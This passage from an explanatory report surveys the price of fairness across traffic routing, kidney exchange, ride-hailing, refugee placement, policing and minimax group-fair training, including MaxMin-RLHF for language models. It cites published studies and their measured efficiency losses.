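However, those 9% now take 11% longer than the drivers on the main road, although the tolerance is 1%. The fewer people an operator burdens, the more it can burden each of them. With a tolerance of 1%, one driver in a thousand could take 11 times as long as everybody else. The average limit causes a smaller welfare loss because it is a weaker rule that does not protect the worst-off person.

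Sometimes neither limit allows any saving in total travel time. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, two routes each consist of a road whose delay equals its traffic, $x$, and a road with delay 1. A shortcut with no delay links the two roads with delay $x$. When 0.75 units of traffic are split evenly between the two routes, every journey takes 1.375. The first driver to use the shortcut would take only 0.75, so everyone else's journey would be 83% longer than the fastest. For small tolerances, both limits therefore keep the shortcut empty, and total travel time stays about 3% above the optimum.

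Su and colleagues also computed approximate solutions for four benchmark networks, including Anaheim and Sioux Falls. The average limit gave a lower total than the worst-case limit at every level they tested, except for one data point.

### When fairness costs nothing

In some problems, the greatest total doesn't depend on how people share it. Suppose three clients share a link that carries 10 units of data per second, and one client's own connection carries only 2. Max-min fairness gives them 2, 4 and 4 units, which add up to 10, the greatest possible total.

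This utility set is a polymatroid. In a polymatroid, the only restriction on non-negative utilities is that each group $S$ can have a total of at most $f(S)$. The limits never fall as a group grows, the empty group's limit is zero, and any two groups satisfy

$$f(S) + f(T) \ \ge\ f(S \cup T) + f(S \cap T).$$

A group is full if its total utility has reached its limit. The inequality implies that when two groups are full, so is the group that combines them. If an option leaves no way for anybody to gain without somebody else losing, each person must belong to a full group, and combining these groups shows that the whole population is full. All such options therefore have the same total. A floor on utility that can be met does not reduce the maximum total, because the decision-maker can start from an option that meets the floor and raise people's utilities until the total reaches the maximum.

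This depends on being able to transfer utility one-for-one between people. If one client valued each unit twice as much as the others did, the utilitarian optimum would favour that client, and a floor for the others could reduce the total. The earlier five-client network didn't allow one-for-one transfers either, so max-min fairness caused a large loss there.

Indivisible goods can also be allocated fairly without any loss of total welfare. *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation* (2024) considers equal numbers of people and houses, where each person either likes a house or doesn't. There is always an allocation that gives as many people as possible a house they like and keeps the largest envy as small as possible.

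### Uncertain demand

*Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2019) studies a planner who must divide a resource, such as doctors, among regions before knowing how many people will fall ill. The division is fair if a sick person has the same chance of treatment in every region. The paper measures the loss from this rule by dividing the greatest expected number of people treated without it by the greatest expected number treated with it.

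If demand in every region follows an exponential distribution, there is no loss. Suppose one region averages 30 patients and another 10, and the doctors can treat 40 in total. The utilitarian optimum equalises the probability that each region runs short, so it splits the capacity 30 to 10. A patient in either region then has a 63% chance of treatment. The same is true whenever the regions' demand distributions are scaled copies of each other, such as Weibull distributions with the same shape.

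For power-law demand, where very large numbers of patients are more likely, the price for $h$ regions is at most $h(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/h)$, regardless of how many patients there are. This bound is 3 for two regions and about 29 for ten. In Donahue and Kleinberg's calculations, the price was often around 1.1.

When demand patterns differ greatly, exact equality can sharply reduce the number of people treated. Suppose the 100 people in one region all fall ill together with probability $p$, the 10,000 in another all fall ill together with probability $p/100$, and the doctors can treat 100. Sending every doctor to the first region treats $100p$ people on average. Sending them all to the second would treat only 1% of its patients, so giving every patient the same chance of treatment keeps that chance just below 1%. The expected number treated then falls to $1.98p$, a reduction by a factor of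 50.5, and larger numbers in the same pattern make this factor as large as one likes.

If the planner allows the chances to differ by up to $\tau$ and can divide the resource freely, the price of fairness is at most $1/\tau$ for any number of regions. The proof lowers every chance above $\tau$ to $\tau$ and leaves the others alone. With a tolerance of 0.1, the price is at most 10, but the planner can leave the worst-served region with nothing as long as no region's chance exceeds 10%. If the planner can allocate only whole units, the $1/\tau$ limit no longer applies.

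### Two parties sharing a machine

*Price of Fairness in Two-Agent Single-Machine Scheduling Problems* (Agnetis, Chen and colleagues, 2019) finds a constant that doesn't depend on the number of jobs. One party wants to minimize the sum of its jobs' finishing times, and the other wants its last job to be as little overdue as possible. Each party's utility is what it saves compared with its worst sensible schedule.

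Max-min fairness applied to each party's share of its own maximum benefit loses at most two thirds of the greatest possible total benefit. Suppose the first party has jobs of 100, 100 and 101 hours, and the second has a one-hour job that is due immediately. Doing the short job first saves the second party 301 hours and the first party nothing. The fair schedule does two of the long jobs before the short job, which saves the first party 2 hours and the second party 101. The total saving falls from 301 hours to 103, a loss of 66%.

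The limit on the loss for two parties with a convex utility set is one half, so indivisible jobs raise it only modestly. Proportional fairness loses at most half when a proportionally fair schedule exists. If both parties want to minimise the sum of their jobs' finishing times, the limit for proportional fairness is still one half. For max-min fairness on shares in the same case, Agnetis and colleagues show only that the limit is at least two thirds.

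### What these cases share

The routing bound and the cases with no loss both depend on there being an option that satisfies the fairness rule and has close to the least possible total disutility. In traffic this option is the equilibrium, and with exponential demand it is the utilitarian optimum. If such an option always has at most $c$ times the least total disutility, then the best option under the cap does too, however many people are affected.

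Such an option is likely to exist when people have similar opportunities and protecting one of them takes little from the rest. Drivers on the same trip can use the same roads, and when one client on a shared link gains capacity, the others lose only that amount in total. In the bridge example, by contrast, saving one person a minute makes 10,000 others lose 99 minutes each.

Randomness can also make people similar enough for the loss to stay small. Glazner and Leshem extend their result on independent random utilities to cases where the number of goods is a fixed multiple of the number of people. The relative loss again tends to zero if very high utilities are rare enough. When the number of people is fixed and the number of goods grows, even giving each good to whoever values it most comes close to max-min fairness, because everyone gets a similar share.

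Even when people's opportunities differ widely, an operator can get a constant bound on the loss by setting each person's cap at their disutility under an efficient option it already knows. The caps then can't raise total disutility above that option's total. But people who do badly under that option get little protection. In the bridge example, the distant driver would still have a 101-minute journey.

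## How much has been lost in organ exchange, ride-hailing and other allocation systems?

In published tests on real allocation data, protecting badly-off people usually reduced the total by a few percent or less. The main exception is kidney exchange, where a strict priority rule once lost a third of the matches. All the figures in the table come from rerunning past data under new rules, not from live systems.

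| System | Who the rule protects | Kind of rule | Measured loss | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | The driver with the lowest earnings | Floor | Under 6% in one round, close to zero over two hours | One third, plus an allowance for pick-up times |
| Refugee placement | Groups with poor job prospects | Floor on each group's average | 0% to 3% | Close to 100% |
| Kidney exchange | Patients who are hard to match | Priority | 4.1% of matches on average, 33.3% in the worst run | Close to 100% |
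| Police deployment | Districts where crimes are least likely to be discovered | Limit on the gap between districts | None at tolerances of 4 to 10 percentage points | None proved for the model tested |

The taxi and refugee studies come closest to testing a disutility cap because they set floors on utility, which limit shortfall. Only the taxi study set a floor for each individual.

### A floor under each driver's earnings

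A ride-hailing platform that maximises the total value of its trips may leave some drivers with little work. Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, studied a platform that collects requests for a short time and then gives each driver at most one. A driver's utility is their earnings so far plus the value of the new trip. They measured a trip's value as its length in seconds minus the time spent driving to the pick-up. The floor on drivers' utility is a share $\lambda$ of the highest level that the worst-off driver could reach.

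Let $E$ be the greatest total utility, $n$ the number of drivers and $\Delta$ the largest difference between what two drivers could gain from the same request. The platform can always meet the floor with a total of at least

$$\frac{2}{2+\lambda}\,(E - n\Delta).$$

A trip has the same length whoever drives it, so $\Delta$ reflects only differences in pick-up time. If those differences are negligible, even setting the floor as high as possible ($\lambda = 1$) reduces the total by at most a third, however many drivers there are.

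The proof starts from the utilitarian optimum and picks a driver below the floor. The platform gives this driver their trip from the max-min solution. If another driver had that trip, that driver moves to their own max-min trip, and so on until a move displaces nobody. Apart from differences in pick-up time, the only loss is the first driver's old trip, which may now go unserved and was worth less than the floor. A chain of moves that lowers the total must involve at least two drivers, since a single driver who moves from below the floor to above it gains. Each driver in the chain then has at least the max-min level. The chain therefore loses at most $\lambda$ times that level and leaves its drivers with at least twice that level in total, which gives the factor of $2/(2+\lambda)$.

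The loss can come close to the limit with only two drivers. Suppose one has already earned 1 unit and the other nothing, and two passengers are waiting, with trips worth 1 and 0.99. The first driver can reach only the better trip, while the second can reach both. Serving both passengers gives a total of 2.99 but leaves the second driver with 0.99. With a floor of 1, the second driver must take the better trip. Nobody can then serve the other passenger, so the total falls to 2, a loss of 33%.

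Lesmana and colleagues then used records of Manhattan taxi trips between 5 and 7 pm in May 2013 to look for settings with large losses in a single round. In the worst one, the highest floor raised the worst-off driver's utility from 51 to 328 seconds and reduced total utility by less than 6%. Many other settings lost under 1%.

The 6% is a share of a total that includes past earnings, which no assignment can change. In this test, the drivers had an average of about 315 seconds of past earnings per waiting request. If each new trip were worth 500 seconds, losing 6% of the total would mean losing about 10% of the new trips' value.

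The two-hour simulation doesn't have this problem because all 2,000 taxis started with no earnings. Every 30 seconds, the platform assigned trips and applied the floor to what drivers had earned so far. Averaged over ten days, the loss was negligible even with the highest floor, although the theorem doesn't cover repeated rounds. A driver who does badly in one round can catch up in the next, so the platform rarely has to give up a valuable trip to help them.

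Theoretical guarantees of drivers' minimum pay can also be loose. In a simulation with 200 drivers, *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) found that the lowest-paid driver earned nearly double the theoretical minimum.

### Floors for groups of refugees

Where a country settles refugees strongly affects whether they find work. In *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment*, Freund, Lykouris and colleagues (2023) tested algorithms that assign each person or family to a place with limited capacity. The algorithms use a machine-learning model's predictions of the chance of employment in each place to maximise total expected employment. The researchers grouped people by age, education or country of origin and set a floor on each group's average chance of employment.

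They tried three floors. The first, the random floor, gives each group at least the average it would have if the agency assigned places at random. The second gives each group what it could achieve alone with its proportional share of the places. The third is the max-min level, the highest average that every group can have at once.

The data cover 1,175 cases in the United States and 1,543 in the Netherlands, all from 2016. With full knowledge of who would arrive, the max-min floor for Dutch age groups reduced total employment by 3%, the largest loss. The other eight combinations of floor and grouping reduced it by 1% or not at all.

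A real agency must place each case before knowing who will come next. An algorithm without floors achieved 98% to 99% of the employment possible with hindsight, and the most protective algorithm with floors achieved 95% to 99%. Random assignment achieved 46% in the Netherlands and 67% in the United States. The floors therefore removed only a small part of the algorithms' gain over random assignment. Without them, some groups' averages fell below half the guaranteed minimum in several tests.

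How much a floor lowers the total depends on how much each group gains from the better locations. In one of Freund and colleagues' examples, members of group A have a 70% chance of finding work in the first location and 40% in the second, while members of group B have 68% and 39%. Sending A to the first location and B to the second gives the highest total employment. Swapping the two groups raises B's chance by 29 points and lowers the total by less than 1%.

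In another of their examples, people in group A have a 90% chance of finding a job in the first location and 70% in the second, while people in group B have 20% and 10%. Each group has 50 people, and each location has room for 50. The optimum sends all of group A to the first location, for 50 expected jobs in total. The max-min floor requires sending all of group B there instead, which reduces the total to 45, a loss of 10%.

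As with other floors set in absolute terms, the loss from a max-min floor on employment rates can come arbitrarily close to 100%, because a group with very poor prospects may need nearly all the good places to reach the floor. The loss from the random floor can't exceed the gap between random assignment and the optimum, because random assignment itself meets that floor. This gap was 54% in the Dutch data and 33% in the American data. With full knowledge of arrivals, the measured loss from the random floor was zero to the nearest percent.

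A floor on a group's average doesn't protect every member, because good placements for some can offset bad ones for others. As of December 2023, agencies in Switzerland and the United States were using assignment algorithms without these floors. Freund and colleagues developed theirs for GeoMatch, a Stanford University tool that recommends places to case workers, who make the final decision.

### Priority for patients who are hard to match

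Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. A kidney exchange lets these patient-donor pairs swap donors. In the US national exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a swap involves at most three pairs, because all the operations must happen at the same time. The exchange also uses chains, in which a donor gives a kidney to a patient they don't know, that patient's own donor gives to the next patient, and so on.

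In kidney exchange, the worst-off patients are highly sensitised, meaning their bodies would reject a kidney from at least 80% of donors. They typically wait about three times as long as others, and an algorithm that maximises the number of transplants tends to pass them over. *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2014) studies a rule that first matches as many of these patients as possible, then maximises the total number of transplants.

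"Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange" proves that, without chains, giving priority to hard-to-match patients almost surely loses at most 2/33 of the matches, or 6.1%, as the pool grows very large. With US blood types, the limit is about 1.5%. In a large pool, an exchange can rearrange swaps to include nearly all hard-to-match patients with no significant loss. The exceptions are patients with blood type O whose donors have type AB. These patients can accept only type O kidneys, and their donors can give only to AB patients, so matching one of these pairs means another pair goes unmatched, but the total loss is small because such pairs are rare.

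Dickerson and colleagues then reran 73 rounds of matching from the UNOS exchange, from October 2010 to August 2013, this time with chains. The rule reduced matches by 4.1% on average, or about half a match per round. Roughly half the rounds lost no matches, but the worst lost a third. Measured by the points that UNOS assigns to each transplant, the average loss was 2.8% and the largest was 19%.

The real average is well above the 1.5% that the theory gives for US blood types. One reason may be that the proof assumes a very large pool in which fewer than 40% of patients are hard to match, whereas the UNOS pool had at most a couple of hundred pairs and about 60% of its patients were hard to match. Small numbers also make the percentages vary more, since losing one match in a round that could match three patients reduces the total by a third.

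In simulated pools of 10 to 500 pairs, the average loss never exceeded about 2%.

Most planned matches in real exchanges never lead to a transplant, for example because somebody falls ill or a later test shows that donor and patient are incompatible. Dickerson and colleagues therefore also maximised expected transplants. When they gave matches very different chances of success, some rounds lost nearly 100% of their expected transplants, because strict priority for hard-to-match patients made the algorithm choose matches that would almost certainly fail.

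Strict priority for hard-to-match patients can lose most of the possible transplants in a single round. Suppose an altruistic donor could either start a chain of 20 transplants or give a kidney to one hard-to-match patient whose own donor suits nobody. Strict priority chooses the single transplant and loses 95% of the total, and the loss grows with the length of the chain. In large random pools, however, chains reduce the loss. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) found that the theoretical loss stays small when chains are included, and *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) reports that adding more chains eventually brings it to zero. Chains help on average because they give the algorithm more ways to reach each patient, but the loss can still be large in a round with only one chain.

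The 2017 work also proposed a rule that directly limits the price of fairness. An operator then knows the largest share of total utility it could lose, but hard-to-match patients no longer have a fixed level of protection. At the time of Dickerson and colleagues' study, UNOS gave these patients extra points instead of absolute priority.

Prioritizing one group can also harm another that is badly off in a different way. *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019) compared hard-to-match patients with those who urgently need a transplant, and found a theoretical advantage to prioritizing the urgent patients.

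### Equal chances for different groups

Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, asked how many fewer crimes a police force would discover if a crime had nearly the same chance of discovery in every district. They used reports from 21 Philadelphia districts between 2006 and 2016, about 564 crimes a day. In their simulation, each officer discovers one crime unless the district has fewer crimes than officers.

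The force lost nothing with 400 officers when the chances could differ by up to 4 percentage points, or with 50 officers when they could differ by up to 10. The result for 50 officers means little, because they can find only about 9% of the crimes, so a 10-point tolerance would allow some districts to have no officers at all. Crimes also outnumber officers by so much that nearly every officer finds one wherever they work, so moving officers between districts hardly changes the total.

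Tighter tolerances can cause sudden losses because the force can't split an officer between districts. It may even have to leave officers without a posting to keep the chances close enough. A limit on gaps allows this levelling down, but a high enough floor prevents it.

Elzayn and colleagues also proved a worst-case bound, but for a different model in which officers stop people at random. In that model, exact equality among 21 districts of equal population can reduce discovered crimes by a factor of up to 21, because all the crime may be in one district. In the Philadelphia simulation, officers never stopped anyone without discovering a crime, so the small losses there don't show that this bound is loose.

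It is also unclear who is worst off in this example. A low chance that police discover a crime is bad for victims, but more police may be bad for residents whom officers stop without reason. The total counts discovered crimes and leaves out both kinds of harm, so it measures police output more than welfare.

A more recent proposal for kidney exchange, *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation* (Zhang, Dai and Li, 2025), also equalises groups. It requires that, among patients who are equally hard to match, each sex and racial group has a similar average chance of selection. Women who have given birth are more likely to be highly sensitised, which makes them harder to match, so equalising men's and women's overall chances could disadvantage highly sensitised men. Comparing only patients with the same level of sensitisation avoids this. The exchange chooses among plans by lottery,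 and the loss was relatively low in simulations. But the rule does not guarantee any patient a minimum chance of selection, because a plan that selects nobody also satisfies it.

### Why the measured losses are often small

The largest losses require an unusual conflict of interests. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, found that the worst-case loss is largest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little. The refugee groups often differed much less in how much they could gain. Freund and colleagues point out that when different groups do well in almost the same places, swapping placements can help one group a lot while barely changing the total.

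Many rules also require little beyond what the utilitarian optimum already provides. In roughly half of the kidney rounds, the strictest rule for matching hard-to-match patients caused no loss, and some of the refugee floors never affected the decision. A measured loss of zero may therefore mean only that the floor was low.

Large systems offer more alternatives. A platform with thousands of taxis can usually find another driver for a passenger, and a large kidney pool contains many possible swaps for each pair. Extra alternatives don't help when protecting one person takes something from everybody, as in the max-min theorem's worst cases or on congested roads where people make different trips.

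### Are the published cases representative?

These results are better evidence about average losses in large systems than about single decisions in small ones. Kidney exchange shows the difference most clearly. The mean loss was 4%, but one round lost a third of its matches. An operator that repeats a decision every week may accept such variation, but a patient who loses a transplant in a bad week may not get another chance.

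Measured losses also depend on what researchers choose to simulate and count. Lesmana and colleagues searched for bad cases in single rounds, which makes the low losses they found more convincing. In their two-hour simulation, however, they placed taxis where demand was high and removed requests that would have left drivers far from new passengers, up to 4% of the total. These choices made drivers' opportunities more alike, and a floor causes larger losses when opportunities differ more. In the air-traffic study, the loss was much larger when measured by passengers' delays than by flights' delays.

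Simulations can also miss practical costs. Bioethics Today's *Out of Sequence Offers* describes a dispute over organs from deceased donors. Every offer takes time, and the organ deteriorates while patients consider it, so if the official order is followed strictly, the organ may not reach anyone in time. Skipping ahead to a patient who is likely to accept can save the organ, but it may seem unfair to those who were next in line and reduce trust in the system. A simulation that assumes instant matches would not count organs lost to delay.

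Other work on organ allocation suggests that existing protections can cause large losses. The US heart allocation rule now gives more weight to medical urgency, and Hasankhani and Khademi (2021), in *Is it Time to Include Post‐Transplant Survival in Heart Transplantation Allocation Rules?*, describe a significant debate about whether this is fair or optimal. In *Proportionally fair organ transplantation allocation rules* (2022), they argue that current measures of fairness cause significant losses in quality-adjusted life-years, which combine length and quality of life. They propose proportional fairness instead, and Cao and colleagues report that in their model of the US heart system, proportional fairness lost less than max-min fairness.

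## How much is lost when a trained model must protect its worst-served group?

In published tests, training a model to protect its worst-served group has often lowered average performance only slightly, and with some language models the average rose. A rise means that ordinary training had not found the utilitarian optimum, which is the model with the best possible average. Most of these tests measured prediction errors or scores from another model, not how well people fared.

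### A cap on each group's error

A predictor is a model that estimates something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. Its errors often fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, put a cap on the average error in each group. If $p_k$ is group $k$'s share of the population and $\epsilon_k(h)$ is the average error of model $h$ in that group, the designer solves

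$$\min_h \; \sum_k p_k\,\epsilon_k(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_k(h) \le \gamma \ \text{ for every } k.$$

This is a disutility cap, $\gamma$, applied to each group's average error instead of each person's disutility. The lowest $\gamma$ that any model can meet is the minimax error. Because every group has the same cap, the overall average error can't exceed $\gamma$ either. Like the floors for refugee groups, this cap protects group averages rather than individuals.

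Suppose a majority makes up 90% of the population and a minority 10%. The standard model is wrong about 10% of the majority and 40% of the minority, or 13% of people overall. An alternative is wrong about 20% of the majority and 25% of the minority, or 20.5% overall. A 30% cap on each group's error rate rules out using the standard model alone. But the designer can choose between the models at random for each prediction. Using the standard model a third of the time and the alternative otherwise brings the minority's error rate to 30% and the overall rate to 18%.

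### Finding the model through a repeated game

Diana and colleagues find such mixtures by simulating a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator keeps an extra weight $\lambda_k$ for each group, which starts at zero. Each round has two steps:

1. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error, counting group $k$'s error with weight $p_k + \lambda_k$.
2. The regulator raises $\lambda_k$ if the group's error is above $\gamma$ and lowers it if the error is below $\gamma$, though never to less than zero.

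The final predictor picks at random among the models from all the rounds.

In the example, the learner starts with the standard model, which puts the minority's error 10 points above the cap, so the regulator raises the minority's weight $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.5, the learner switches to the alternative. The minority's error is then 5 points below the cap, so the regulator lowers the weight. Since the weight rises twice as fast as it falls, the learner uses the standard model in about a third of the rounds. The weight settles around 0.5, which is the shadow price of the cap.

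The proof that this works assumes that the learner can always find the best model for the current weights. This is true of linear regression, but no efficient method is known for yes-or-no predictions, so the algorithm is only a heuristic there. With four groups and a tolerance of 0.01, the guarantee also holds only after about 250 billion rounds, compared with about 7,000 for a similar game that finds the minimax model. A designer therefore has to check the groups' errors directly.

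### What the cap cost in tests

Diana and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in 1,594 US communities, grouped by the largest racial group in each. The model with the lowest overall error had a mean squared error of 0.005 in white-plurality communities and did worst in Black-plurality ones. The minimax model, which minimizes the largest group error, brought that error down to just under 0.02. Error in white-plurality communities rose to slightly less than that, nearly four times its earlier level. As the largest group error fell, overall error rose at an increasing rate.

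Another test used COMPAS, a dataset of arrests in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether 4,904 people would reoffend within two years. The groups were based on race and sex. The minimax model's error ranged from 0.295 in the best-served group to about 0.325 in the worst-served. A model trained to equalise errors did worse for every group, with errors of 0.38 to 0.39.

A model with equal errors across groups can never be better for any group than the minimax model. If every group has error $g$, the minimax model's largest error is at most $g$, so no group has a higher error under it. When groups don't overlap, a designer could equalise errors at the minimax level by adding deliberate mistakes for the better-served groups. The COMPAS groups do overlap, because everyone has both a race and a sex, and the equalising algorithm found only a model that was worse for every group.

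The false positive rate is closer to a measure of harm, because wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend may keep them in jail. The COMPAS model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping this rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%. Lowering the cap to zero raised overall error to 44%, the same as predicting that nobody will reoffend. But overall error counts every mistake equally, and an unnecessary detention may matter much more to the person detained than a mistaken release does to anyone else.

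The crime and COMPAS figures also come from the models' training data, and a cap that holds there may fail for new people. In a test on internet traffic, the largest group error was 0.0022 in the training data and 0.0029 in new data, where a different group had the largest error. The difference is tiny in absolute terms, but the error in new data would have exceeded a cap set at the training figure by about a third.

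### When people adapt to the classifier

People may change their behaviour once they know how a classifier works. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) extends the method to this case and gives each group its own cost of adapting. For example, some applicants can pay for a tutor who raises their test scores without making them readier for college. The designer publishes a classifier, people adapt if the benefit to them exceeds the cost, and the designer then counts the errors.

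Choosing classifiers at random no longer guarantees a convex set of outcomes. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and the effort of reaching the pass mark has a disutility of 0.8. If the designer always applies the pass mark, the applicant makes the effort and gets in. If the designer applies it half the time and otherwise rejects everyone, the effort brings an expected benefit of only 0.5, so the applicant doesn't make it. Their chance of acceptance drops from 1 to 0, instead of to 0.5. The 2024 paper restores convexity, and so makes the repeated game work again, by having the designer draw a classifier and announce it before anyone responds.

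In tests on real data, this method protected the worst-off group better than methods that ignored adaptation. The tests measured prediction error, which doesn't include what people spend on adapting. Diana and colleagues review earlier work which found that making a classifier harder to manipulate can widen the gap between groups in how much qualified people must spend to be accepted.

### How limited data adds to the loss

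More recent work on predictors shows that some of the loss comes from too little data. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why subgroups may fare differently. If even the best model makes some mistakes, keeping overall error low can conflict with keeping the gaps between subgroups small. Even if a perfect model exists, the learner may not find it, because a random sample can contain too few examples from some subgroup. Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee small gaps.

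*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies the second problem for linear regression. It separates the weight a planner gives to a group's errors from the amount of data the planner has about that group. A planner can therefore collect more data about a badly served group without giving its errors more weight. The paper calls the extra weighted error from limited data a welfare loss, though it is a measure of prediction error. More data can reduce this part of the loss without changing the fairness rule, so it isn't a loss due to fairness.

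Other recent work applies the minimax aim to more kinds of model. *M²FGB* (2025) uses it in gradient boosting, which builds a predictor by repeatedly correcting the errors of simpler ones. The paper gives an example of a classifier that is no better than another for any individual, yet scores better on a measure of equal losses. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found that minimax training also did well on six measures of unfairness, including gaps between groups, and outperformed uniform sampling. But such gaps are weak evidence of how much accuracy was lost by protecting the worst-served group.

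### One reward model for everyone

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue that a single reward model can't serve groups with different preferences.

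Their argument starts from how the reward model combines people's choices. If group $u$ provides a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons, the reward model learns the weighted average of the groups' preferences:

$$p(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2).$$

Suppose 80% of people always prefer response A and the other 20% always prefer B. The reward model learns that A wins with probability 0.8, so it gives A a higher score. A language model trained on that score will mostly produce A, so the minority will rarely get the response it wants.

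Chakraborty and colleagues then compare the trained model with one made for group $u$ alone. Under their assumptions, the group loses at least $C\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$ in reward, where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $C$ depends on the model and the training. This minimum loss is larger for small groups with unusual preferences. Using more reward models cannot eliminate the loss when groups want opposite things, because no single model can then match a separate model for each group.

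MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward $r_u$ for each group and trains the language model $\pi$ to solve

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,] \; - \; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the response. The last term is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. To find the groups, the method assigns each person to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains the reward models, and repeats. At each step of the main training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

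If the penalty is negligible and a preferred response is worth 1, the max-min solution in the example is to produce A and B half the time each. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a loss of 37.5%, which is within the 50% limit that the budget-division argument gives for two options. Language models already sample their responses, so this mix needs no separate lottery.

### What happened to the majority

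The first test of MaxMin-RLHF involved little conflict between groups. Simulated users rated film reviews written by GPT-2, an early language model. Of these users, 80% wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but long, while max-min training made them both positive and short. The majority had little to lose because a review can easily be both.

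A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of user groups. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates for each group.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
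| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

When one group was ten times as large as the other, the single reward model left the minority worse off than before training. Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points and didn't lower the majority's. At ratios of two to one and six to one, the majority sometimes did better with a single reward model, but by no more than about one point. Max-min training had the higher average in every comparison, even when the groups were weighted by size.

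The max-min models learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the equal-groups row is the fairest comparison. The gains in that row were between 1 and 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The win rates also measure how often GPT-4 judged an answer better, but not by how much, so they don't measure welfare.

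### Training on the minimum

Later comparisons are less favourable to training on the worst-served group alone. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared three ways of combining groups' rewards. The first uses the average, the second uses the minimum, and the third, their adaptive method, gives every group some weight but more to those that have scored badly so far. A group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. When the groups' scores are almost equal, the method switches to a plain average.

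The experiments used three small language models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, trained on two sets of survey questions. One set covers public opinion in many countries, and the other covers demographic groups in the United States. In one task, the model had to predict how people would divide among the possible answers. In the other, it had to rank the answers from most to least popular. The model gave a single response for all groups, and the reward was how closely that response matched each group's answers, as estimated by another model. The scores therefore measure agreement with estimated survey answers, not welfare.

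The table shows ranking results on questions the models had not seen in training. Each cell gives the average score across groups, then the score of the worst-served group. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Survey and model | Trained on the average | Trained on the minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| World, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
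| World, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Training on the minimum always gave the worst-served group a higher ranking score than training on the average did. The largest loss was for Llama on the world survey, where the average score fell by 14% and the worst group's score rose by 0.014. But relative to its untrained score of 0.363, Llama lost 46% of the improvement that training on the average achieved.

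The adaptive method had a higher average than training on the minimum in all six cases, and a higher worst-group score in four. It also did better on both measures in most of the prediction tests. For Gemma on the world survey, it scored 0.861 on average and 0.843 for the worst-served group, while training on the minimum scored 0.834 and 0.808. The clearest exception was Qwen on the US survey, where training on the minimum averaged 0.823 and the adaptive method 0.780.

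If the adaptive method gives the worst-served group a higher score than training on the minimum does, then training on the minimum has not found the max-min solution. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the model learns less when trained on the minimum because each step takes only the worst-served group into account.

Another reason may be that training maximises a different minimum from the one used in the final evaluation. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, an earlier study by the same team (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), defines the reward for each answer as the lowest score any group gives it. The final evaluation averages each group's scores over all questions and then takes the lowest average. Suppose one model scores 1 for group A and 0.2 for group B on half the questions, and the reverse on the other half, so both groups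 average 0.6. A second model scores 0.4 for both groups on every question. Training on the question-by-question minimum favours the second model, since 0.4 is more than 0.2, although both groups do worse on average. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this problem by comparing groups' expected rewards over many prompts.

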